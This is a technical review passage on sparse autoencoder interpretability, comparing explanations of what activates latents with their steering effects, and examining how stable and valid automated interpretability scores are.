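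| Description made from | Llama 3.1 8B MLP: input | Output | GPT-2 Small residual: input | Output | GPT-2 Small MLP: input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| Token change | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All three sources | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 37.1 |

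Descriptions based on activating texts do far better on the input test in all three groups. On the output test, the differences between single methods are mostly within the margin of error, and output-based descriptions have no advantage in GPT-2 Small's residual stream.

Even the Gemma result looks different after correcting for guessing. If the judge recognises the effect of a share $k$ of the latents and guesses on the rest, the pass rate is $k+(1-k)/3$. A pass rate of 49.2% then corresponds to recognising 24% of the effects, and 56.5% corresponds to 35%. Relying on activating texts accounts for this 11-point difference. The rest of the shortfall affects both kinds of description, probably because many steered texts are hard to match with any description.

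For Gemma's latents, an explainer that received both kinds of evidence scored 6 to 10 points higher on each test than the best single method. For Llama's MLP latents, joining the finished descriptions instead of the raw evidence gave the best output result (55.5%) but lowered the input result to 39.1%.

The paper also tests explanations selected by correlation score. The research lab Transluce had generated several descriptions of each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the one with the best score. These descriptions passed the input test 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for ordinary ones and 71% to 74% for output-based ones. Selecting by score therefore improved the descriptions of what activates the neurons, but the output-based descriptions still did better on the output test, which checks how well a description captures what a neuron does.

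### Latents that detect and latents that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that a latent that fires on apples is usually the wrong one for getting a model to write about apples. They give each latent an input score, which is the share of its top-activating tokens that are among the 20 tokens ranked highest in its vocabulary projection.

For the output score, they amplify the latent strongly while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest among possible next tokens. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

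$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Because the vocabulary is so large, the term in brackets is close to 1 for any token ranked near the top. The output score is therefore roughly the probability of one of the 20 tokens under steering.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. Most had a high value on only one of the two scores or on neither. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low.

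A low input score in a late layer means that the tokens that activate the latent differ from those it seems to promote. The latent's inputs may still be easy to describe. For example, a latent that fires on "United" and promotes "States" could have an input score of 0, even though the explanation "the word 'United'" might have a correlation close to 1. In such cases, a correct input explanation is likely to mislead about the output.

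### Four latents in detail

Three of Arad and colleagues' examples show how the prediction goes wrong.

| | "Primary" latent | "Contact" latent | "Hair" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 18 | 22 |
| Top tokens in the projection | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "contact", with "lenses" lower down | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.215 | 0.81 |
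| Word that steering produces | "school" | "lenses" | "hair" |

"The word 'primary'" is a good explanation of the first latent's inputs, since 82% of the latent's top-activating tokens are on its list. But it is a poor guide to how steering with the latent changes the model's output. Slight amplification had no effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a". Medium amplification turned the sentence into one about a teacher, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school" with an occasional "primary".

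The "contact" latent behaved similarly. Its explanation would be at least as accurate, but steering with it produced a sentence full of "lenses". A latent for forms of "have" made the model write "been", and one for "long" made it write "term". Arad and colleagues checked this pattern by measuring how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Steering with latents that had high input scores tended to produce words that often accompany the latent's top token.

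These latents seem to make the model continue as though it had just read the word. Someone who knows this could predict "lenses" from the explanation "the word 'contact'". The explanation misleads only people who assume that a latent promotes whatever activates it. The output score rests on a similar assumption, since it counts only tokens on the latent's own list. "Lenses" was on the list for "contact", while "school" was presumably not on the list for "primary". That may be the main reason why the "contact" latent has a substantial output score and the "primary" latent has almost none.

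The "hair" latent has the opposite problem. None of its top-activating tokens is on its list, so an explanation based on those tokens could easily leave out hair. Yet it was the best of the three for steering. At a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with "her hair a mess".

The fourth case, from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, is a latent in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B with written explanations based on both its inputs and its outputs. The explanation based on the texts that activate it is "References to political events and milestones", which suggests that amplifying the latent should produce political text. When the researchers amplified it, the tokens that changed most were words for periods of time, particularly weeks and weekends, along with some programming terms. Vocabulary projection also gave days, weeks and months, and neither output-based description mentions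 politics.

Descriptions of a latent's inputs and outputs sometimes make more sense together. Another of their latents fires on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. It probably helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would suggest by itself.

### Intervention scoring

The "reputation" latent that Paulo and colleagues found in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B resembles the "hair" latent, because it fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation. The intervention score that they proposed for such latents is, for an explanation $z$,

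$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\log p(z\mid i)-\mathbb{E}_{g}\log p(z\mid g)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $i$ is a continuation that the model generates with the latent amplified, $g$ is one that it generates without amplification, and $p$ is the probability that a scoring model assigns to the explanation given the text. Very strong amplification would make any latent easy to explain, because the model would repeat the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength until every latent changed the next-token probabilities by about the same amount.

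The score passed two basic checks. Latents from a trained autoencoder scored higher than those from a randomly initialised one, and explanations scored higher for their own latents than for others. In layer 32, many latents with poor fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe, and the score had a slightly negative correlation with the fuzzing score.

Arad and colleagues and Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite this negative correlation as evidence that scores based on inputs are a poor guide to causal role. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two scores belong to different explanations of the same latent. The fuzzing score is for an explanation based on texts that activate the latent, while the intervention score is for one based only on which tokens became more probable under steering. The result shows that a latent with a poor input explanation may have a good output explanation,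 but not how well either explanation would do on the other test. The correlation was also close to zero in the early layers, where effects were generally hard to describe, and in the last layer.

### Better input explanations

*SAEExplainer* scores each explanation on both inputs and effects, so it can show whether explanations that describe the inputs better also describe the effects better. The table compares Neuronpedia's default explanations, which GPT-4o mini wrote from activating texts, with explanations from GPT-5 and from the paper's own trained explainer. It gives pass rates in percent for two layers of each model.

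| Model and layer | Default: input | Output | GPT-5: input | Output | Trained: input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first | 62.7 | 62.7 | 77.0 | 63.3 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second | 70.3 | 57.3 | 86.3 | 64.0 | 84.3 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first | 49.0 | 69.3 | 63.3 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second | 56.0 | 69.0 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 77.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first | 67.3 | 64.0 | 72.7 | 62.0 | 82.7 | 67.7 |
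| Gemma 2 27B, second | 38.3 | 33.0 | 46.7 | 40.0 | 51.0 | 38.3 |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 as the explainer raised the input score by 13 points on average but the output score by only 3. In one layer, the output score fell by 2 points while the input score rose by 5. The pass rates from 2025 are therefore out of date as a measure of what explanations can achieve, but the gap between input and output scores remains even with a much stronger explainer.

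The trained explainer gained more on outputs, about 8 points over the default. Its training rewarded explanations for producing texts that activate the latent. But the explainer also receives the latent's direction, which is what the latent adds to the network, and may infer some of the effect from it. The output gain therefore may not show that a good enough input explanation also covers the effect. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first round of rewards for activation raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5. That ratio is close to the one for GPT-5, which does not receive the direction.

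### Choosing latents for steering

This mismatch affected the results of AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, which found that SAE latents steered poorly compared with other methods. Arad and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was using the wrong latents, so they reran its test on Gemma 2 9B without the latents whose output score was below 0.1. The benchmark's score combines ratings of how well the text reflects the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instructions.

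| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the original result. Relative to their own rerun, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and only 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered averages also exclude concepts whose latents failed the threshold, while the other methods' averages include them. AxBench's original assessment of SAE latents was still too harsh, but prompting remained far ahead, and the filter identifies the concepts that latents can steer towards without supplying latents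 for the rest.

In a separate test, a strict filter raised the average number of listed tokens in each steered text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random had no significant effect. This result is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and success. The filter also helped among late layers alone, so it does more than pick out the layers closest to the output.

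Arad and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of steering for social biases, by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024, for the point that selecting latents by their activations makes steering less reliable. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods and tasks and found that choosing the latents with the highest statistical association with a behaviour is suboptimal. It gives a different explanation, that an autoencoder often splits one concept among several latents and a ranking by association may miss some of them. Latents whose directions were similar to that of a probe for the behaviour steered about equally well. If that is the main problem, the best-correlated latents can still help with steering, but a developer needs others too.

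### Where the two descriptions agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions from activating texts and from vocabulary projection for 100 random latents of Gemma 2 2B.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Output description is a broader version of the input description | 23% |
| They cover different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

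The comparison included only descriptions that passed both tests. This excluded the worst failures, so the true share of similar descriptions may be lower.

Some evidence that a latent's inputs and outputs agree comes from latents that had never fired on the texts in Neuronpedia's dataset. The researchers wrote prompts for 1,850 of these "dead" latents from their output-based descriptions and tokens. In the residual stream, 62% of the latents fired on at least one prompt, but only 9% of the MLP latents did. A single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough to activate 73% of the revived latents. Many latents therefore respond to tokens that they also promote or suppress. However, the researchers tried up to 1,600 prompts on each latent and did not compare the results with random tokens, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the number of attempts.

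### Models trained to explain themselves

Explanations may also mislead because an outside model writes them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Neuronpedia's explanations to describe its own latents. Its explanations had an average simulation score of 0.45, slightly better than the 0.43 of Neuronpedia's explanations for the same latents. Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way to explain Llama's latents, scored 0.41.

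This gain is only on the input side, because both the training examples and the simulation score concern what activates a latent. In a second experiment, more relevant to effects, Li and colleagues trained models to predict the result of an interchange intervention. For example, while Qwen3-8B processes "Paris is the capital of", the experimenter replaces its activations at one word, across a block of layers, with those from a sentence about Rome. The explainer must predict whether the answer changes and, if so, what it becomes.

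| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Whole prediction correct | F1 for whether the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 24.4% |

Half of the interventions left the answer unchanged, so an explainer that always predicted the original answer could score about 50% in the first column. The F1 score, averaged over changed and unchanged cases, is better evidence because that strategy would score only 33%. Qwen3-8B clearly learned something from training about how interventions affect it, and it learned more than Llama did.

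But the model learned this from the results of thousands of interventions, and it had to reason about whole lists of activations, not single units. The experiment shows that models can learn to predict the effects of interventions in words when researchers train them on those effects. It gives no reason to expect that explanations trained or selected to fit activations will also predict effects.

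### How common the mismatch is, and where it is greatest

The input and output descriptions of an SAE latent usually differ at least somewhat. Even in the favourable sample of 100 latents, the two were similar for fewer than half, though they mismatched completely for only 13%. More often, the input explanation concerns a related subject but is narrower than the effect, or describes the word before the one that the latent promotes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, mostly from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

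The evidence on depth seems contradictory. Arad and colleagues found the highest output scores in the last third of the network, and Paulo and colleagues found that effects were easier to explain in later layers. *SAEExplainer* tested five depths of Gemma 2 9B and found the lowest output score 90% of the way through the network, although the input score there was above 80%. The output score was highest at 30% depth, where Arad and colleagues found almost no effect on the listed tokens.

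The tests measure different things, which could explain why they disagree. A judge who reads the explanation "the word 'primary'" and sees a text full of "school" would probably match them, while Arad and colleagues' output score would be close to zero. Late latents, in contrast, often have a clear effect that differs from what activates them, so an accurate explanation of their inputs can still mislead the judge about what to look for. An input explanation is therefore most likely to mislead about the output in the last third of the network. Around the middle, explanations do worse on both inputs and outputs, so it is harder to tell whether the two disagree.

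The kind of latent matters too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well descriptions made from output evidence alone predict inputs. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, these descriptions scored only 3.5 points lower on the input test than descriptions made from activating texts. The gap was 15 points in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, 33 points for GPT-2 Small's MLP latents, and 34 points for Llama 3.1 8B's MLP latents. The GPT-2 MLP gap may partly reflect poor output-based descriptions, since these did little better than chance even on the output test. Llama's output-based descriptions passed the output test 51% of the time, so they did contain information about the latents' effects. The large gap for Llama therefore suggests that its MLP latents tend to respond to one thing and promote another.

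## Whether the score measures the explanation at all

Comparing input scores with output scores makes sense only if each score depends on what the explanation says. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 question whether input scores do. A score also depends on which texts the researcher sampled, how the software built the test items, and how predictable the unit's activations were.

### Scores that change with the texts

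van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when a researcher alters the settings of the scoring pipeline. They took about 250 latents from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored them by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Then they varied one setting at a time: the corpus, the random draw of activating texts, the model that writes the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. The scoring model stayed the same throughout.

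They measured stability by the intraclass correlation (ICC),

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the lasting differences between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single latent's score from one setting to the next. The ICC is 1 if every latent keeps its score. It is close to 0, and can come out slightly negative, if repeated scores for one latent differ as much as scores for different latents. Values below 0.5 count as poor. The table gives Pythia's ICC first and Apertus's second.

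| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation hardly affects its simulation or detection score, which suggests that these scores depend on meaning. But the differences between latents' simulation scores disappear with a new draw of texts from the same corpus, so they must have come mostly from the particular texts. The explanations stayed similar in meaning across all these changes, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

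van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable in every condition, and it is the only method whose scores change a great deal when someone merely rewords the explanation. With a new draw of texts, however, fuzzing was the most stable of the four, though still poor.

Unstable scores are a particular problem for anyone who uses them to choose units. For every method except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as they would by chance. Changing the corpus had a similar effect. Some of that change is legitimate, since a latent for programming code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the top ten by simulation also overlapped no more than chance between the Pile and C4, both collections of general web text.

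The settings also affected scores more than the architecture of the sparse autoencoder did. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the architecture for less than 7%. The highest share for architecture was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. The researchers conclude that comparing two architectures on one corpus and one draw is unreliable.

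That conclusion is too strong for random draws, because such comparisons use averages. The largest difference between architectures on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, for simulation. With 250 latents per architecture and independent errors, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.09. A change of corpus is more serious because it can shift the average itself: Pythia's mean simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four corpora. Two papers that use different corpora could therefore report different averages for the same autoencoder. (The study covers one layer per model and a single scoring model, and its authors regard the variance shares as approximate.)

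### A rule that ignores the explanation

A stable score could still reflect something other than the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* tested this on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results for 500 random latents of GPT-2 Small. The language-model judges averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that counts the marked tokens and uses neither the text nor the explanation reached 0.969.

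The rule works because the software marks active and inactive texts differently. In a text that activates the latent, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the text's maximum. An inactive text has no such tokens, so the software marks $n$ tokens at random, where $n$ is the average number of tokens with any activation in the active texts, rounded up. Weak activations count towards $n$ but often fall below the 30% threshold, so inactive texts have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9 for active texts. The rule classifies a text as inactive if it has exactly $n$ marks and as active otherwise.

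The rule needs to know $n$, which the judges did not know. A version that does not use $n$ answers "active" whenever a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the same run. On another 500 latents, this version reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the judges. On a small set of results for Gemma 2 2B, its advantage was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The current version of Delphi has a different flaw. It marks the same position in every inactive text, and a rule that checks this position reached 0.978.

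Correlation scores have a similar problem. Neuronpedia's stored examples for these latents are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the active examples the highest activation is on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others, without using an explanation, gives an average correlation of 0.73.

In OpenAI's top-and-random data, some of the credit comes from telling strong texts from weak ones. The paper separates this part of the correlation from the rest:

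$$r = \eta\hat\eta\, r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_w$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation after subtracting each text's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the predicted and true averages. $\eta^2$ is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between texts, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that predicted each text's true average activation at every token would score $\eta$. Over 400 neurons, that score averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. An explanation that names the right topic deserves credit for identifying the texts with high average activation, but the overall correlation doesn't show how much of the score comes from doing so.

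None of this proves that the judges used the cues. The paper tested this by giving inactive texts the same pattern of marks as active ones, which reduced the counting rule's score to 0.499, no better than guessing. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two judges, stayed within 0.001 of 0.861. The other judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used a cue, since it accepted active texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Gemini 2.0 Flash is no longer available for a retest.

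The paper also cautions that its results do not show that published rankings of latents or autoencoders are wrong. For 49 latents, simulation scores on Neuronpedia's examples had a rank correlation of 0.73 with scores on ordinary text. The author could recheck only one published difference between autoencoders, and it barely changed when the cues were removed. But the test for distorted rankings was weak. When the author planted a cue in the data for half of the latents, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

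### Networks that have learned nothing

Even a judge that relies on the explanation can give a high score to a unit of no interest. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with randomized weights. Fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped at the largest size, but the random networks scored lower when the models were small.

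A random network can have predictable units because its input is already orderly. Each occurrence of a token enters the network as the same list of numbers, its embedding. Suppose these embeddings are random vectors of length 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Almost all pairs of them are close to perpendicular. A unit that points along the embedding of "papers" has an activation of 1 on that token, while its highest activation on any of 50,000 other tokens would be about 0.07. With a threshold of 0.1, the unit fires only on "papers", so the explanation "the word 'papers'" would have a correlation of 1.

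Random layers don't necessarily destroy this structure. If the input is a sum of a few active directions, $x=Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

This is again a sum of a few directions, with the same $z$. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments, random networks seemed to preserve sparse structure or even add to it. They do not settle which effect matters more. As a control, they gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and the fuzzing scores fell almost to chance.

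The untrained Pythia-6.9B had a latent that fired on the word "papers" in texts about proofreading, abrasive papers and vehicle documents, so it responded to the token regardless of its meaning. In this case the score was right about which inputs activate the latent, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network had learned a concept.

Heap and colleagues tried to tell such latents apart by measuring the entropy of each latent's activations over different tokens. Entropy is low if a latent fires on only one or a few tokens. It stayed low at every depth in random networks but rose in the later layers of trained networks. Some latents in the trained networks had both high entropy and a high score. These are better candidates for something the network learned, but averaging the scores obscures them.

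Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their most successful baseline starts each latent's direction at random and keeps its cosine similarity to that starting direction at 0.8 or above. Using this baseline's explanations to identify activating texts gave an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. But the baseline still learns a good deal, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. When they chose what each latent responds to at random and kept it fixed, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

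*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film reviews through a randomly weighted version of the language model BERT, and several directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. One likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about which words a text contains.

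Méloux and colleagues propose testing every finding against randomised versions of the same network. For example, if training made no difference to the score, the trained network would have only a one-in-20 chance of outscoring all 19 randomised versions. They consider this a very weak requirement, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same data even in a trained network. The problem extends beyond correlations. They cite a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of causal abstraction, which test explanations by intervening on the network, can in general also produce explanations for random networks.

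### Bad descriptions and bad units

A low score is ambiguous too, because the description may be poor or the unit may have no simple description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids the first possibility by scoring latents without writing descriptions. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps the description and uses four measures to find the cause of the mismatch.

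- Clarity: a model writes texts that fit the description. If $\text{AUC}$ is the probability that such a text activates the unit more than a random text does, clarity is $|2\,\text{AUC}-1|$.
- Responsiveness: the same formula, applied to natural texts that a model has sorted by whether they express the concept.
- Purity: how consistently the natural texts with the strongest activations express the concept.
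- Faithfulness: how much changing the unit's activation can increase the share of generated texts that express the concept.

One latent fires on the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because random natural texts seldom mention belts, but clarity was low because a model writing about belts rarely uses that phrase. This pattern suggests a fault in the description, and it reveals overly broad explanations that random negative examples miss. For another latent, the description captured the main concept but purity was low, which shows that the unit also responds to other things, a problem that a better name for the main concept would not fix.

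Puri and colleagues also examined Transluce's descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity, so selecting by simulation score did not favor neurons that respond to a single concept. However, van der Ben and colleagues found that purity had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about zero across draws of texts, so a diagnosis of one unit from one set of texts may not be reproduced with another set.

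Faithfulness is the only one of the four measures that concerns outputs. If $R_0$ is the share of generated texts that express the concept when the unit is at zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any other setting, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

If the share rises from 10% to 25%, for example, faithfulness is 0.17. SAE latents in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B also had an average faithfulness of 0.17, with an average responsiveness of 0.78. For neurons in the same layer, responsiveness was similar, at 0.74, but faithfulness was 0.01. The neurons may still matter to the network, since the measure does not count suppression of a concept.

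*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues that judging latents one at a time misses faults in the set as a whole. Ideally, latents and concepts would match one to one. The paper examined more than 600 autoencoders, paying special attention to dominant latents, which account for a large share of the total activation. A judge used each latent's explanation to rank three texts by how strongly they activate the latent. Guessing would give the correct ranking one time in six. The judge was correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and two of the seven architectures did not show it.

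Duplication was more pronounced, with the most dominant quarter having 1.64 times the average rate of near-duplicates (latents that add almost the same direction to the network's activations). In one autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", and they fired together on only seven tokens. Yet adding either latent's direction raised the score of the same next word, by 0.56 and 0.61, and their overall effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. Accurate explanations of what activates them would describe the two latents as different, although they have nearly the same effect on the output.

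### What better scoring can repair

People who defend the scores can answer most of these criticisms with better experiments.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Identical settings for everything under comparison | Differences between pipelines | Biases built into those settings |
| Repeated draws and confidence intervals | Luck in the choice of texts | Poor predictions on other kinds of text |
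| Held-out natural text without construction cues | Answers that the test items give away | Counterexamples too rare to appear |
| Shuffled or random explanations | Scores that any explanation would get | Explanations that are only partly right |
| Randomised networks | Structure that exists without training | Learned units that the network doesn't use |

The best evidence that a score can depend on the explanation comes from *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. The paper used passages cut from ordinary web text at random points, so that a token's position gave no clue to its activation. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, simulated the activations. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 after they were shuffled among latents. Most of the 0.331 came from predicting which tokens within a text activated the latent. When an open model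 with 8 billion parameters did the simulation, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019.

Repeating the draw helps only if the latents differ consistently. The average of $K$ draws has a reliability of

$$\frac{K\cdot\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(K-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

The ICC for detection on Pythia was 0.18, so a researcher would need 14 draws to reach 0.75. The ICC for simulation was about zero, so no number of draws would be enough, and the researcher would need more texts per draw or a different method.

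Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive error limits for several scores of vision models. For the area under the ROC curve, with $N$ images of which a share $\rho$ contain the concept, the error exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)N}}$$

with a probability of at most $\delta$. With 10,000 images and a concept that appears in one of every 1,000, the 95% limit is 0.43, too wide to be useful. Narrowing it to 0.05 would take about 740,000 images. The limit for plain accuracy is only 0.014, but accuracy hardly changes when an explanation of a rare unit is wrong, so a narrow interval doesn't make it a good score. Yan and colleagues also resample the images many times to produce a set of candidate concepts for each neuron, with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. They use "faithfulness"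 for a concept's similarity to the neuron's activations, while Puri and colleagues use it for an effect on the output.

van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* would add the best result that any rule can achieve on the same items without the explanation. These standards would make it possible to tell whether an explanation predicts a unit's activations better than chance, better than a shortcut and more consistently than luck would allow.

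The safeguards in the table would not turn a claim about what activates a latent into a claim about how it affects the output, because they all still compare predictions with activations. The latents for "the" and for possessives could pass every safeguard with two different explanations and still have nearly the same effect. Testing the effect requires an intervention, and interventions need baselines too. On the RAVEL test, which transplants latents to change one fact and leave others alone, Korznikov and colleagues' most successful baseline scored 0.73 and the normal autoencoder scored 0.72. Autoencoders with completely random directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62, so the test detects some learning, but a score of 0.6 is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the network uses.
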